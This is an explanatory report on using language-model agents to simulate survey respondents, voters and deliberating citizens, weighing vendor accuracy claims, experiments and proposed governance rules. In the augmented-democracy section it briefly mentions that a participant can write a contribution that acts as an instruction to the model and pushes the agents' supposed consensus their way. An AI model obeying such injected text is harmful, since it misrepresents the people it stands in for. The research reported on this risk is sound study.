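Residents are tied, with 40 percent on each side. The simulation shows supporters ahead by 51 percent to 29, yet it scores 95.6 percent. An even split, which requires no data, scores 94. With five options, even the worst possible answer scores 60 percent, because the errors can total at most 200 points, an average of 40 per option. On a yes-or-no question, an average error of 4.5 points would be respectable for a cheap survey. The score means little unless readers also know the number of options and what a simple guess would score.

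Electric Twin also reports 92 percent on a stricter measure, NDAM, compared with about 94 percent for real people answering the same question twice. This comparison also needs a baseline, since simply choosing the most common answers reached three quarters of the retest figure in the Stanford interview study.

The company neuroflash says it tested 11,000 personas from the United Kingdom and the United States against human answers that it had kept out of training. Holding out answers is sensible, but if other people's answers to the same questions stayed in the training data, the test shows little about how well the personas would answer questions on a new policy.

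### A test against seven human samples

The largest published test of Electric Twin appeared in July 2026. Warner and Michael Muthukrishna, who works at the London School of Economics and New York University, gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the United Kingdom through seven online sampling services. The questions covered household finances, grocery shopping, social media and military intervention in Ukraine. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the synthetic answers fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. Muthukrishna said that a synthetic audience could "stand in for a human panel and get you to the same place".

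The human samples differed significantly on all seven substantive questions, and Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* puts the gap in voting estimates at 10 to 20 points. A wider range is easier for a simulation to match. If seven samples put support for the congestion charge anywhere between 38 and 56 percent, a simulation could predict either a clear defeat or a clear win and still fall within that range. Weighting the samples by age, gender, education and voting history removed more than 80 percent of the differences, so matching the weighted results would be a much harder test.

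Occasionally falling outside the range wouldn't be a serious failure, either. An eighth sample of the same quality as the other seven would give the highest or lowest result a quarter of the time, so it would fall within their range on about five questions out of seven. A synthetic audience that falls within the range on "most questions" is therefore roughly as good as one more ordinary online panel. That would be useful for a cheap first look, but such panels are a low standard for a decision about national policy.

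Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors hold shares in the company. They preregistered it, and a separate polling firm handled the human fieldwork. Warner described the study as having "independent oversight", though he co-led it.

Prolific, which sells access to human participants and supplied one of the seven samples, has the opposite commercial interest. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a survey of 996 Americans that Prolific's researchers tried to reproduce with increasingly detailed personas, up to full interview transcripts. They concluded that simulation suits exploratory research but can't replace measurement. The two companies disagree about how impressive the results are, but the Electric Twin study also recommends using synthetic audiences for exploratory work before a larger human survey.

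### Selling to Whitehall

Warner would like British ministries to use his product. He suggests the energy department could use it to look for ways to increase a policy's impact and to test its second-order effects. The Treasury interests him because it can't try out its policies in public without moving markets, so officials "just have to land things and hope they work".

A simulation would let the Treasury keep its plans secret, but the 96 percent figure and the seven-sample study both concern answers to survey questions, and neither shows that a simulation would predict the plans' effects. The effects of a tax depend on what people do and how they respond to one another, and the evidence for simulations is weakest there. Warner himself stresses interaction, comparing society to a flock of swallows in which each bird flies differently than it would alone.

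He makes a better case when he describes how little evidence officials often have. When he worked on the government's ten-point plan for a green industrial revolution, many questions had no survey data behind them, and the answer was always that there was no time to get any. The alternative to a simulation is then an adviser's guess, which may be worse. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters in the 70-experiment study, so a simulation could plausibly help officials choose between messages. A department could test this by recording its advisers' guesses and the simulation's predictions before its next survey results arrive.

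So far, Warner's account is mostly about how hard it is to sell to government. A supplier has to join procurement frameworks and complete their documents, and he says "there's almost a whole industry just to get in". During the first lockdown, his team in Downing Street used emergency rules to buy survey data on public behaviour, but those rules were no longer available by the second and third. The interview names no department that has bought Electric Twin's product. The company has prominent connections in government. Tarre (2026), in *Simon Case joins AI startup Electric Twin ethics board*, reports that Case, a former head of the civil service, joined the board in June 2026. But his appointment isn't evidence that any ministry uses the tool.

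The documented customers are companies. Electric Twin lists the mobile operator Lebara and News UK, which owns *The Times*. *The Times* tested the system on a tenth of its audience data that it had held back, and Digiday reports a score of about 92 percent. The newspaper then used the synthetic audience to judge the appeal of a podcast. A ministry may never find out whether a simulation misled it, whereas a publisher that misjudges a podcast loses some money and soon sees the mistake in the listening figures.

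### Aaru and the 2,000 votes

Aaru, a New York company founded in 2024, builds agents from data such as credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, and surveys these agents in place of people. Ned Koh, one of its three founders, argues that "people lie" in surveys, so a model should learn from what they do. In *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026), the company's main evidence on elections is New York's mayoral primary. Aaru simulated all the voters, nearly 2 million by this account, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count.

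It isn't clear whether the 2,000 votes are the error in turnout, in one candidate's total or in the winner's margin. It also isn't clear which election is meant, because only about 1.1 million people voted in the Democratic primary of June 2025, while around 2 million voted in the general election that November.

Aaru's error of 2,000 votes in 2 million is 0.1 percentage points, whereas the polls and the synthetic respondents in Verasight's Senate test were typically off by several points. Aaru's result was probably partly luck. If a model's errors on a candidate's share follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, its chance of coming within 0.1 points is only 2.7 percent. But if a company makes 25 independent forecasts of that kind, for different candidates and races, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 49 percent. Aaru's result is therefore impressive only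 if the company had said beforehand which forecast to judge it by.

Aaru's simulated voters have also been wrong. The news site Semafor reported at the time that they narrowly favoured Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. Many pollsters made a similar mistake in that close race, so the error doesn't show that the method is worse than polling. Still, one success isn't enough to judge Aaru's accuracy. A fair record for the 2026 midterms would include every forecast Aaru made, with proof that each dates from before 3 November.

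Koh tells prospective clients, "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model." He invites them to supply an old survey, which Aaru reruns without seeing the original answers. This is a better test than rerunning a published poll, because a language model may have memorised the published results. But clients keep the test results private, and those who saw poor results have no reason to appear in a sales presentation.

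In one rerun that Koh does describe, Aaru's agents answered a survey about wealth that the accounting firm EY had given to 3,600 people in 30 countries. In EY's survey, 82 percent said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, while Aaru's simulation put the figure at about 40 percent. Measured against the survey, this is an error of about 42 points. Koh counts it as a success because, he says, only 20 to 30 percent of heirs actually stay. He may well be right, and a simulation that corrects for people's false statements about themselves would help a city planning a congestion charge. But if Aaru can treat a match with the survey as proof of accuracy and a mismatch as the respondents' error, no result can count against the model. The client therefore has to choose the survey or the real outcome as the standard before seeing the prediction. The true figure may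 also have been in the language model's training data, since wealth managers often discuss losing heirs.

Koh did not disclose the system's architecture or how it reduces political bias, so outsiders can judge Aaru only by its predictions. Roytburg's list of clients and investors includes EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer, but no government or party. In December 2025, investors expecting a still-small market to grow substantially valued the company at a headline price of $1 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was still below $10 million.

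### When a party could use simulated voters

Public evidence that parties use these tools is harder to find than advice on how to use them. One advice piece, Allen Porter's *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), appeared in the political consultants' magazine *Campaigns & Elections* on the day of the 2026 midterms. Porter imagines a campaign manager who, on the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think. A reasonable-sounding answer arrives within minutes, but no voter gave it. Porter worries more about plausible answers than absurd ones because a campaign would notice an absurd one.

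*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers parties a decision matrix for simulated focus groups. In an ordinary focus group, six to ten people discuss a topic with a moderator. Parties use these groups to hear how voters reason and influence one another, and to try out messages.

The matrix begins with the group's purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, Novelli and colleagues require a human-led group, even when little is at stake. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their personas and leave out minority views. In one experiment they cite, repeated simulated sessions soon stopped producing new ideas. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that models simulate average behaviour well but do poorly with the outliers who can shift a group's opinion.

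If the party only wants to compare messages or prepare for an attack, it may use a simulation, depending on two further considerations. One is deployment risk, meaning the harm that a wrong result could do. The other is empirical grounding, which has five levels:

- personas that a language model invents from a prompt;
- agents anchored in data about real people;
- either of these with a quick check against human answers;
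- groups that mix people and agents;
- fully human groups in which AI only assists.

| Deployment risk | Typical use | Grounding required to test messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Internal learning | Invented personas or data-anchored agents |
| Operational | Reversible choices, such as scheduling | Data-anchored agents, with or without a human check |
| High-stakes | Paid advertising, targeting | At least a human check, and validation with real people before deployment |

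Suppose a local party that supports the congestion charge wants to use agents to cut thirty slogans to five for discussion at its next meeting. The matrix allows even invented personas here, because the party is comparing messages, the result stays inside the party, and members can bring back a discarded slogan. The party should treat the five as a rough shortlist, because the agents may have rejected the slogan that real voters would like best.

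The same party might also consider an alliance with a rival that wants to exempt suburban drivers. Novelli cites whether to enter an alliance as an example of a high-risk decision that a party shouldn't base on a simulated focus group. If the party wants to know whether its supporters would see the alliance as a betrayal, it is asking how people make sense of politics, so it needs human groups from the start. If it has already decided on the alliance and wants to compare two ways of announcing it, it could use a simulation with a human check to find likely objections, but it would still have to test the announcement on real voters before making it.

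The example shows that the way a party words its request can affect which rule applies. A strategist can present almost any question about what voters care about as a comparison of messages, and so avoid the strictest rule. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. With synthetic respondents this might take an afternoon, because reordering the facts in a persona can move an estimate by ten points.

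The matrix is also less precise than it looks. For operational decisions it accepts data-anchored agents, but in the paper's own worked example of a national campaign, such agents are "no longer sufficient" at that level, and the party runs three live groups. (In this imagined campaign, the simulation ranks message A first, but real voters respond most strongly to message B.)

Grounding describes the data behind the agents, not how well they predict. Columbia's detailed digital twins were barely more accurate than agents given only demographic facts, yet the matrix would count both as data-anchored. A party could satisfy the rule for operational decisions with a system that had failed every test on the subject. Requiring a score on similar past questions would close this gap, but it would also bring back the problem of misleading accuracy figures.

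Novelli and colleagues also expect regular use to change the parties. When a simulation takes hours and a human focus group takes weeks, staff under pressure will choose the simulation, and over several elections they may lose the ability to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. The researchers concede that a cheap simulation might still help a party that could never afford focus groups. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about the public too. If leaders learn from AI what people supposedly think and repeat it to them, an artificial opinion could become part of the real debate.

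### GoLaxy's profiles

A party or a hostile state could use the same matrix to mislead voters. Novelli and colleagues would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, refining messages meant to keep certain groups from voting, and using simulated groups to improve disinformation. They acknowledge that the bans would need enforcement, and that all three uses require only the capabilities a party would use to understand its own supporters.

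The Chinese company GoLaxy is the best-known firm that appears to have combined AI with influence work for a state. In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported on internal company documents that Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson had obtained. The researchers said GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, profiles potential targets and produces tailored content for fake accounts to post. They also link the company to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or done psychological profiling, and former US officials said the company had not run a campaign in the United States.

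These reports describe profiles of real people and fake accounts that post to them. They don't establish that GoLaxy first tested its messages on a simulated population, or that its campaigns changed anyone's mind. An operator can use a profile to choose whom to approach and on what subject, but to predict the reply, the operator would need an agent that responds as that person would.

Turning a profile into such an agent takes little work, since the Stanford researchers put each interview transcript into a prompt. Making the agent accurate is much harder, particularly for the politicians in GoLaxy's files. Aaru tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, but could not reliably predict what they would do, even with decades of their public statements. Ordinary voters make far fewer public statements, but an operator who wants to influence them doesn't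 need to predict what each one will do. As with the leaflets, knowing which message works best on average would be enough, and a state has the money to test a shortlist of messages on real people.

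## Simulated citizens in public deliberation

Governments sometimes want to know what citizens would think after studying and discussing a question. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a panel of ordinary people, give them briefing materials and time to talk, then survey them again. This is slow and expensive, so a ministry might prefer to simulate the discussion with agents. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, set two conditions for trusting such a simulation. The agents must show the same pattern of opinion across demographic groups as the population, and they must respond to what the other agents say. The researchers checked both with Korean survey questions, then compared the agents with a real deliberative poll.

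### Opinions before the discussion

The researchers used 640 ready-made Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each agent answered eight questions from two national surveys by choosing between two positions, such as putting environmental protection first or putting economic growth first. The table gives the average error for the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. The last row gives the error of a guess made without a model.

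| What the model received | Average error |
|---|---|
| No persona | 41 points |
| "You are a South Korean citizen" | 39 points |
| Four demographic facts | 30 points |
| Full profile with a life story | 31 points |
| (Guessing 50 percent on every question) | 9 points |

The agents were often nearly unanimous on questions that divided Koreans. Nearly all of them preferred flexible working hours to higher parental leave pay, compared with 61 percent of survey respondents. They also did no better than chance at showing which of two groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

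The way the builder collected answers could explain much of the exaggeration in the tests by Pew and Verasight, but it explains little here. When Jang and colleagues sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one, the average error was still 31 points. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

### Changing sides without hearing the others

The researchers put six agents in each discussion group, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the transcript so far and spoke once. The researchers privately asked each agent for its position before the discussion and after each round.

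The transcripts look like good deliberation. Two other language models scored them, and by the third round 94 percent of contributions responded to a specific earlier point. The agents gave an average of 4.1 distinct reasons by the end, up from 2.3 in their first turn, and 35 to 50 percent of the agents changed sides.

The researchers then ran the same groups again as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The groups' final positions were nearly the same. On housing support, for example, an average of 5.70 of the six agents favoured one position after a discussion and 5.55 after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference between the two conditions was less than half an agent. Hearing the others did affect some groups, mostly on the one question that had divided the GPT-6-sol agents from the start.

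A single line in the prompt, reminding each agent of its own position before it first spoke, had a far larger effect. It cut the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides from about half to 1 percent or less. Someone building a simulation could therefore make the public open-minded or stubborn without changing anything about the simulated people. An official reading the transcripts would have trouble noticing this, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on respect, reasoning and responsiveness as groups in which many did.

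### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017 a South Korean committee asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It surveyed them at the start, after they had received information, and after a three-day discussion session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, giving each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then talked in groups of six.

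The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
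| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Their final figures were wrong by 10 to 29 points, while repeating the result of the first survey would have been wrong by 2.2 points.

The panel's figures look steady partly because they leave out undecided members, whose share of the panel fell from 35.8 percent to 3.3 percent. Among all members, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent. When the researchers let the agents reserve judgment too, between 11 and 67 percent did so at the start, depending on the model. After the discussion, the agents' split between resuming, halting and undecided still differed from the panel's by 13 to 29 points in total variation distance.

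All six models correctly named the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, yet their agents voted the other way. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

In another experiment, the agents gave little weight to one another's arguments. Each agent read an argument against its own position, and the researchers varied only the label identifying the argument's source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert, and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant. People may also trust an expert more than a stranger, but a simulation in which agents mainly follow themselves can't show how citizens would persuade one another.

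The agents ordered groups more accurately than they had in the policy surveys. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points at the start, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. These personas included a political party, which probably helped, since models rely heavily on party cues. The figures for each group were still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

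The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one, which had expert presentations, questions and moderators. The agents got two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns to speak. A longer simulation might follow the panel more closely, but it would have to correct for initial differences, because five of the six models already differed significantly from the panel before any information or discussion.

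### Which arguments, and how many people hold them

Jang and colleagues conclude that discussions between agents may be better suited to bringing out arguments than to representing a public. Agents can represent a public only if they hold each view in the right proportion, but they can bring out an argument if just one of them mentions it once.

Suppose a fifth of a city's residents worry that a congestion charge will stop carers from reaching their patients, but each agent has only a 5 percent chance of raising this. The simulation would understate the concern by a factor of four. Yet if the agents are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 raises it is

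1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

A model's training data contains many arguments on both sides of most public questions, so the model can produce a good list of them even without data on how many people hold each view. But the agents aren't really independent, because one model generates them all. If the model never generates a particular objection, adding more agents won't help.

The Korean surveys recorded opinions rather than arguments, so Jang and colleagues couldn't check whether their agents raised the arguments that citizens would. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for simulating reactions to product and policy changes, provides more direct evidence. In 16 cases with a record of the real public reaction, the simulated reaction included 67 to 90 percent of the concerns people had raised, depending on which language model judged the results. That is useful for a first draft, but the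 missed concerns could include one that makes the policy fail.

Officials also can't tell from a list of concerns which ones to act on. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of participation in urban planning, points out that a simulated audience can suggest questions about cost or timing but can't show how many people needed to ask them. A planner needs that number to judge whether leaving something out of a proposal matters.

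### Augmented democracy in Brazil

The Korean agents had to infer opinions from descriptions of people. In an earlier project, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained models to predict people's choices about proposals, using real choices about the same proposals. They were interested in a form of government in which each citizen has a software agent. Elections make people choose between whole bundles of policies, but with agents to reduce the effort, citizens could express a view on each policy separately.

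The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed visitors pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The dataset has 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political ideology. The best model, Llama-2 7B, was right 76.7 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

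The models predicted participants' choices better than a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose a proposal of Lula's over one that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model was right at least 80 percent of the time. The models also predicted choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict, with 65 to 77 percent accuracy.

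This shows that the models learned something beyond left and right, but the bundle rule is easy to beat because some proposals are popular with nearly everyone. A harder test would compare the models with a rule that always picks whichever proposal the training participants liked more, since that rule also uses real answers but no information about the individual.

The predictions were most useful for estimating the group's overall ranking of the proposals. The choices of a random 5 percent of the participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding predicted choices for the other participants raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points. These results describe how well the method estimated the preferences of the 267 volunteers, not of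 Brazilians as a whole. All six models predicted the choices of left-wing and college-educated participants more accurately than those of others. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full augmented democracy.

Those models are now old, and later work has moved from predicting choices to letting agents take part in decisions. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge an agent by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the real person. They fine-tuned models to stand in for people seeking a consensus, and report that this is feasible. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, extends the Brazilian work to political parties, using agents built from the records of Swiss lawmakers. The thesis also covers a new danger, in which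 a participant writes a contribution that works as an instruction to the language model and pushes the supposed consensus in their favour.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and then joins discussions while the user is away. The agents' opinions tended to converge. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same phrase. Opinions based on an interview about the topic varied more, although there were only 33. Agents with longer profiles of their users didn't produce more distinctive opinions.

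### If the forecast were perfect

Even if researchers solved all these problems and a city could predict exactly what every resident would say about its congestion charge, it still wouldn't have their consent. A person consents by giving someone else permission, which they can also refuse, make conditional or withdraw. A forecast is only knowledge that others have about a person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a clinic that tries out treatments on a model of a patient called Diego before treating him. Even if the model correctly predicts that Diego would agree to an operation, the surgeon still has to ask him.

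This argument applies when a simulation replaces a hearing, a consultation or a vote, because people who take part in those can do more than supply information. It doesn't rule out using an accurate simulation as one would use an opinion poll, since a poll isn't consent either and few people object when governments use polls.

A perfect simulation would list residents' objections to the charge, but the city could ignore the list. Residents can keep objecting by organising, calling a journalist or going to court. They can also reject the question. Asked whether the charge should be $5 or $8, a resident might say that the city should run night buses first. Agents that may only choose between the two prices can't give this answer, however well they represent her.

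People also learn from taking part. If the Korean committee had correctly forecast the 59.2 percent and cancelled the event, it would have had the same number, but the third of the panel who began undecided would not have worked out what they thought. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* uses this as its main argument against treating democracy as a way of collecting preferences, and gives augmented democracy as an example of that approach. It cites Alexis de Tocqueville's view that juries are worth having, even though judges are quicker and make fewer legal errors, because serving on one teaches citizens to take responsibility. However, a panel of 471 teaches very few of a country's citizens. That is a reason to hold more such events, but it also means that cancelling one loses less than the argument suggests.

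Finally, people who have taken part in a public deliberation can hold officials to account, because they know what they said and can ask why the city ignored it. With a simulation, officials choose the questions, own the transcript and decide whether anyone else sees it.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose using language models in formal democratic decision-making. They argue that the models should not automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or replace the fair and open procedures that people need when they disagree deeply. They see more promise in using the models in informal public life, where people look for information, form groups and scrutinise their leaders.

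### Groups that nobody consults

The best reply to this objection is that it compares simulation with an ideal most people never experience. Governments make many decisions without consulting anyone, and the consultations they do hold can go badly wrong. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a legal paper, notes that US agencies have received millions of comments on proposed rules, many of them fake. It argues for comparing a simulation with the realistic alternative, which may be no consultation or one that commercial or political interests can hijack. Even honest consultations tend to hear from some groups more than others. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025) explored AI "digital representatives" for Rotterdam partly because participation there is so unequal.

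Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried something similar at a three-day assembly of 19 students on how to make their campus more sustainable. The students were volunteers who already cared about the subject, and no university staff or local business owners took part. A tool based on GPT-4o used the discussion to create personas of people missing from it and generate objections they might raise. One persona was a small business owner who worried about costs. The students added questions about small businesses, worded much like the tool's, to their list for an expert panel, but they rejected most of the tool's other questions as too general or repetitive.

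The reply holds in a case like this because the personas added points to a discussion between people, who could judge those points for themselves. Nobody counted the personas' views as votes, and the assembly would otherwise have gone ahead without those points. The reply also holds for small decisions that no government would consult on, such as the wording of a reminder letter, and in an emergency that leaves no time to ask.

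The case for using personas is much weaker when officials treat a persona as the group's own view. Models are often least accurate for the people whom surveys rarely reach, and there is little data to reveal the errors. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or staff whether the personas represented their views. A persona that misrepresents a group can be worse than none, because without one, people can at least see that the group is missing. According to the legal paper, the case for real consultation is stronger when the stakes are high or a decision deeply affects a minority.

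The reply also assumes that the alternative stays the same once a simulation is available, but a department that would have held a public meeting may then decide it no longer needs one. One of the students warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) predicts that tight budgets and political pressure will push agencies the same way. *Cognitive Digital Twins* adds that institutions may prefer a simulation because real people put up more resistance. These are predictions about how institutions will behave, not measurements, but the incentive is plain. A city expecting a hostile meeting about its congestion charge would save money and avoid the hostility by running a simulation instead.

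Luo and colleagues would therefore allow a community to be simulated only with its participation. The Habermolt website goes further than most projects in this direction. Its users can read and correct the notes that their agent keeps about them, and can edit or withdraw any opinion it has submitted for them. The site also sends them a weekly email highlighting a statement that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an agent's statement counts in the discussion whether or not its user has read it.

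## Rules proposed for commissioning and using simulations

In April 2026, Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed three preconditions, including participation, for any simulation that informs a consequential policy decision. No law requires anyone to meet them. Professional bodies and European legislators have made rules that bind some sponsors and vendors, but these mostly concern disclosure, personal data and direct attempts to influence voters.

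### One model, two users

Luo and colleagues begin with two models that could each do good or harm. A model of the crowd at a large event can help planners find weak points in an evacuation, as at the graduation ceremony. It can also show an attacker how to cause the most disruption. A model of a country's immigrants could help a government compare support policies by their effects on jobs, schooling, housing and health care. A nativist government could use the same model to plan deportations, or cite its forecasts to justify harsher border controls.

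They argue that the two uses differ in how much power the institution using the model has over the people being simulated. They want rules that address misuse as well as honest error, but a rule that reduces error can make misuse easier. If immigrants correct the model's mistakes about how families react to a raid, the model becomes more useful both to officials who want to help those families and to officials planning the next raid. A community that expects a hostile government may have good reason to refuse to help correct the model.

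### Groups that past policy excluded

One precondition is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Suppose a city's officials used to turn away immigrants who asked about a housing benefit. The records would show few applications, and a model fitted to them would predict little demand for a new benefit. Testing the model's accuracy against the same records would not reveal the problem. Once the prediction is in a policy document, later modellers may calibrate their models to it.

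Luo and colleagues therefore set three requirements before such a simulation plays a significant role. The developer must validate it against the community's own reports of its experience, work with that community to gather the calibration data, and state which differences within the group the model can't capture. If this isn't possible, the sponsor should leave the group out and say so prominently in the policy record.

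They also argue that collecting more data can't solve the problem by itself, because past discrimination shaped the historical record. This is too pessimistic for some questions. For example, the city could offer the benefit through a charity in a few districts and count who applies. Their validation standard is also flawed, because it counts any divergence between the simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. If fewer residents switched to the bus than said they would, a simulation that correctly predicted this might fail the test.

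### Participation in a national simulation

Luo and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. They also want communities to help validate it, receive the results in plain language, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation before it informs a recommendation. They don't think it is enough to show people the finished results and ask for comments.

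A neighbourhood could do this, but even the evacuation project that Luo and colleagues cite as promising seems to have met the standard only in part. Emergency planners shaped the simulation over sixteen months, but the researchers learned how graduates' families behaved by filming them.

A government can't design a model together with fifty million people. A panel chosen by lot could stand in for them, but it can easily miss small groups. A random panel of 471 people, the size of the Korean one, has a 39 percent chance of including no one from a group that makes up one in 500 of the population. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them. A parliament could approve the simulation on everyone's behalf, but the majority could then approve a model of a minority over that minority's objections.

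Refusals can also distort the result. In the first congestion charge example, simulated support was 46.75 percent. Suppose older suburban residents, the group most opposed to the charge, refuse to take part and the city leaves them out. They are 35 percent of adults and contribute 10.5 points to the total, so support among the rest is

(46.75 − 10.5) / 0.65 ≈ 55.8 percent.

The city would have turned a minority into a majority by respecting one group's refusal, so it would have to report the result as the opinion of the other three groups only.

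### Finding an independent validator

The remaining precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The sponsor should not control the validation, and the people affected need a way to challenge both the model and its use. Luo and colleagues give a legal reason for accountability. American law offers remedies when a policy falls hardest on a protected group, but a court must be able to trace the decision to an identifiable actor. If the agency, the vendor and the minister blame one another, the people harmed may have no case.

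Deciding who could do the validation is harder. Polling companies have the skills but profit if simulations fail, while vendors profit if simulations succeed. A national statistics office has good data but may depend on the government that commissioned the work. University researchers and public auditors are often better placed, though some researchers hold shares in vendors.

A well-designed test can make up for some of this. A validator could put new questions to a few hundred people and keep their answers secret until the vendor has submitted its predictions. The vendor wouldn't have to reveal how its system works. Freezing the forecasts before the vote gave Verasight's Senate test similar protection.

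Nobody can check a forecast for a policy that hasn't been tried. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* suggests restricting the claims instead, by matching the depth of validation to the question and claiming only broad qualitative patterns when the agents vary too little. Fewer than half of the 21 studies it reviewed explicitly assessed how much the agents varied. A city that followed this rule could report that its agents raised an objection about carers, but not that 12 percent of residents share it.

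Luo and colleagues propose recording much of this information in "simulation development and deployment reports". Developers would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that validation was sufficient. They would also state who should interpret the results, and add each new use's successes and failures to the report. The idea comes partly from model cards, short documents that describe how well a machine learning model performs.

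Their list omits two important questions: how many versions the developer tried before choosing one, and what score any automated search was set up to raise. A city that searched for the clearest leaflet and one that searched for the most persuasive could give the same answers to every question on the list. Full publication also carries a risk, since a detailed report on a stadium model could help an attacker. The developer might have to show some of it only to an auditor.

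### Choosing the settings that give the right answer

The number of versions matters because a sponsor can often get the result it wants by changing the set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much the results can change. Cummins took the answers that 85 people had given to two psychological questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and simulated them in 252 ways. The versions differed in the model, the demographic facts in the persona, the grouping of the questions, and either the reasoning effort or the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

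The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated people it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the version of the simulation. The closest version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. The correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

The typical version predicted the correlation between the two attitudes almost as well as data from real people did. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into two halves, the simulations missed the correlation in a half by a median of 0.26, compared with 0.24 when he used the other half to predict it. But a sponsor who wanted to show that the two attitudes go together, or that they conflict, could have found a defensible version to support either claim. Good performance on one measure also did little to predict performance on another.

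Cummins then returned to the study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to fill in a person's missing survey answer from their other answers. In the original simulated data, the pattern of associations between answers correlated at 0.72 with the pattern among real people. Across 53 usable alternative setups, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. One of the field's founding results therefore depends heavily on how the researchers set up the simulation. Cummins used models from 2025 and earlier, but the newer ones were no better than the older ones.

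For the congestion charge, suppose defensible versions of the simulation give an average support of 47 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results follow a bell curve, a version chosen at random shows a majority 27 percent of the time. If the city tries ten versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one shows a majority is

1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

Versions that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. But a city can run hundreds of versions and publish one without falsifying any of its numbers.

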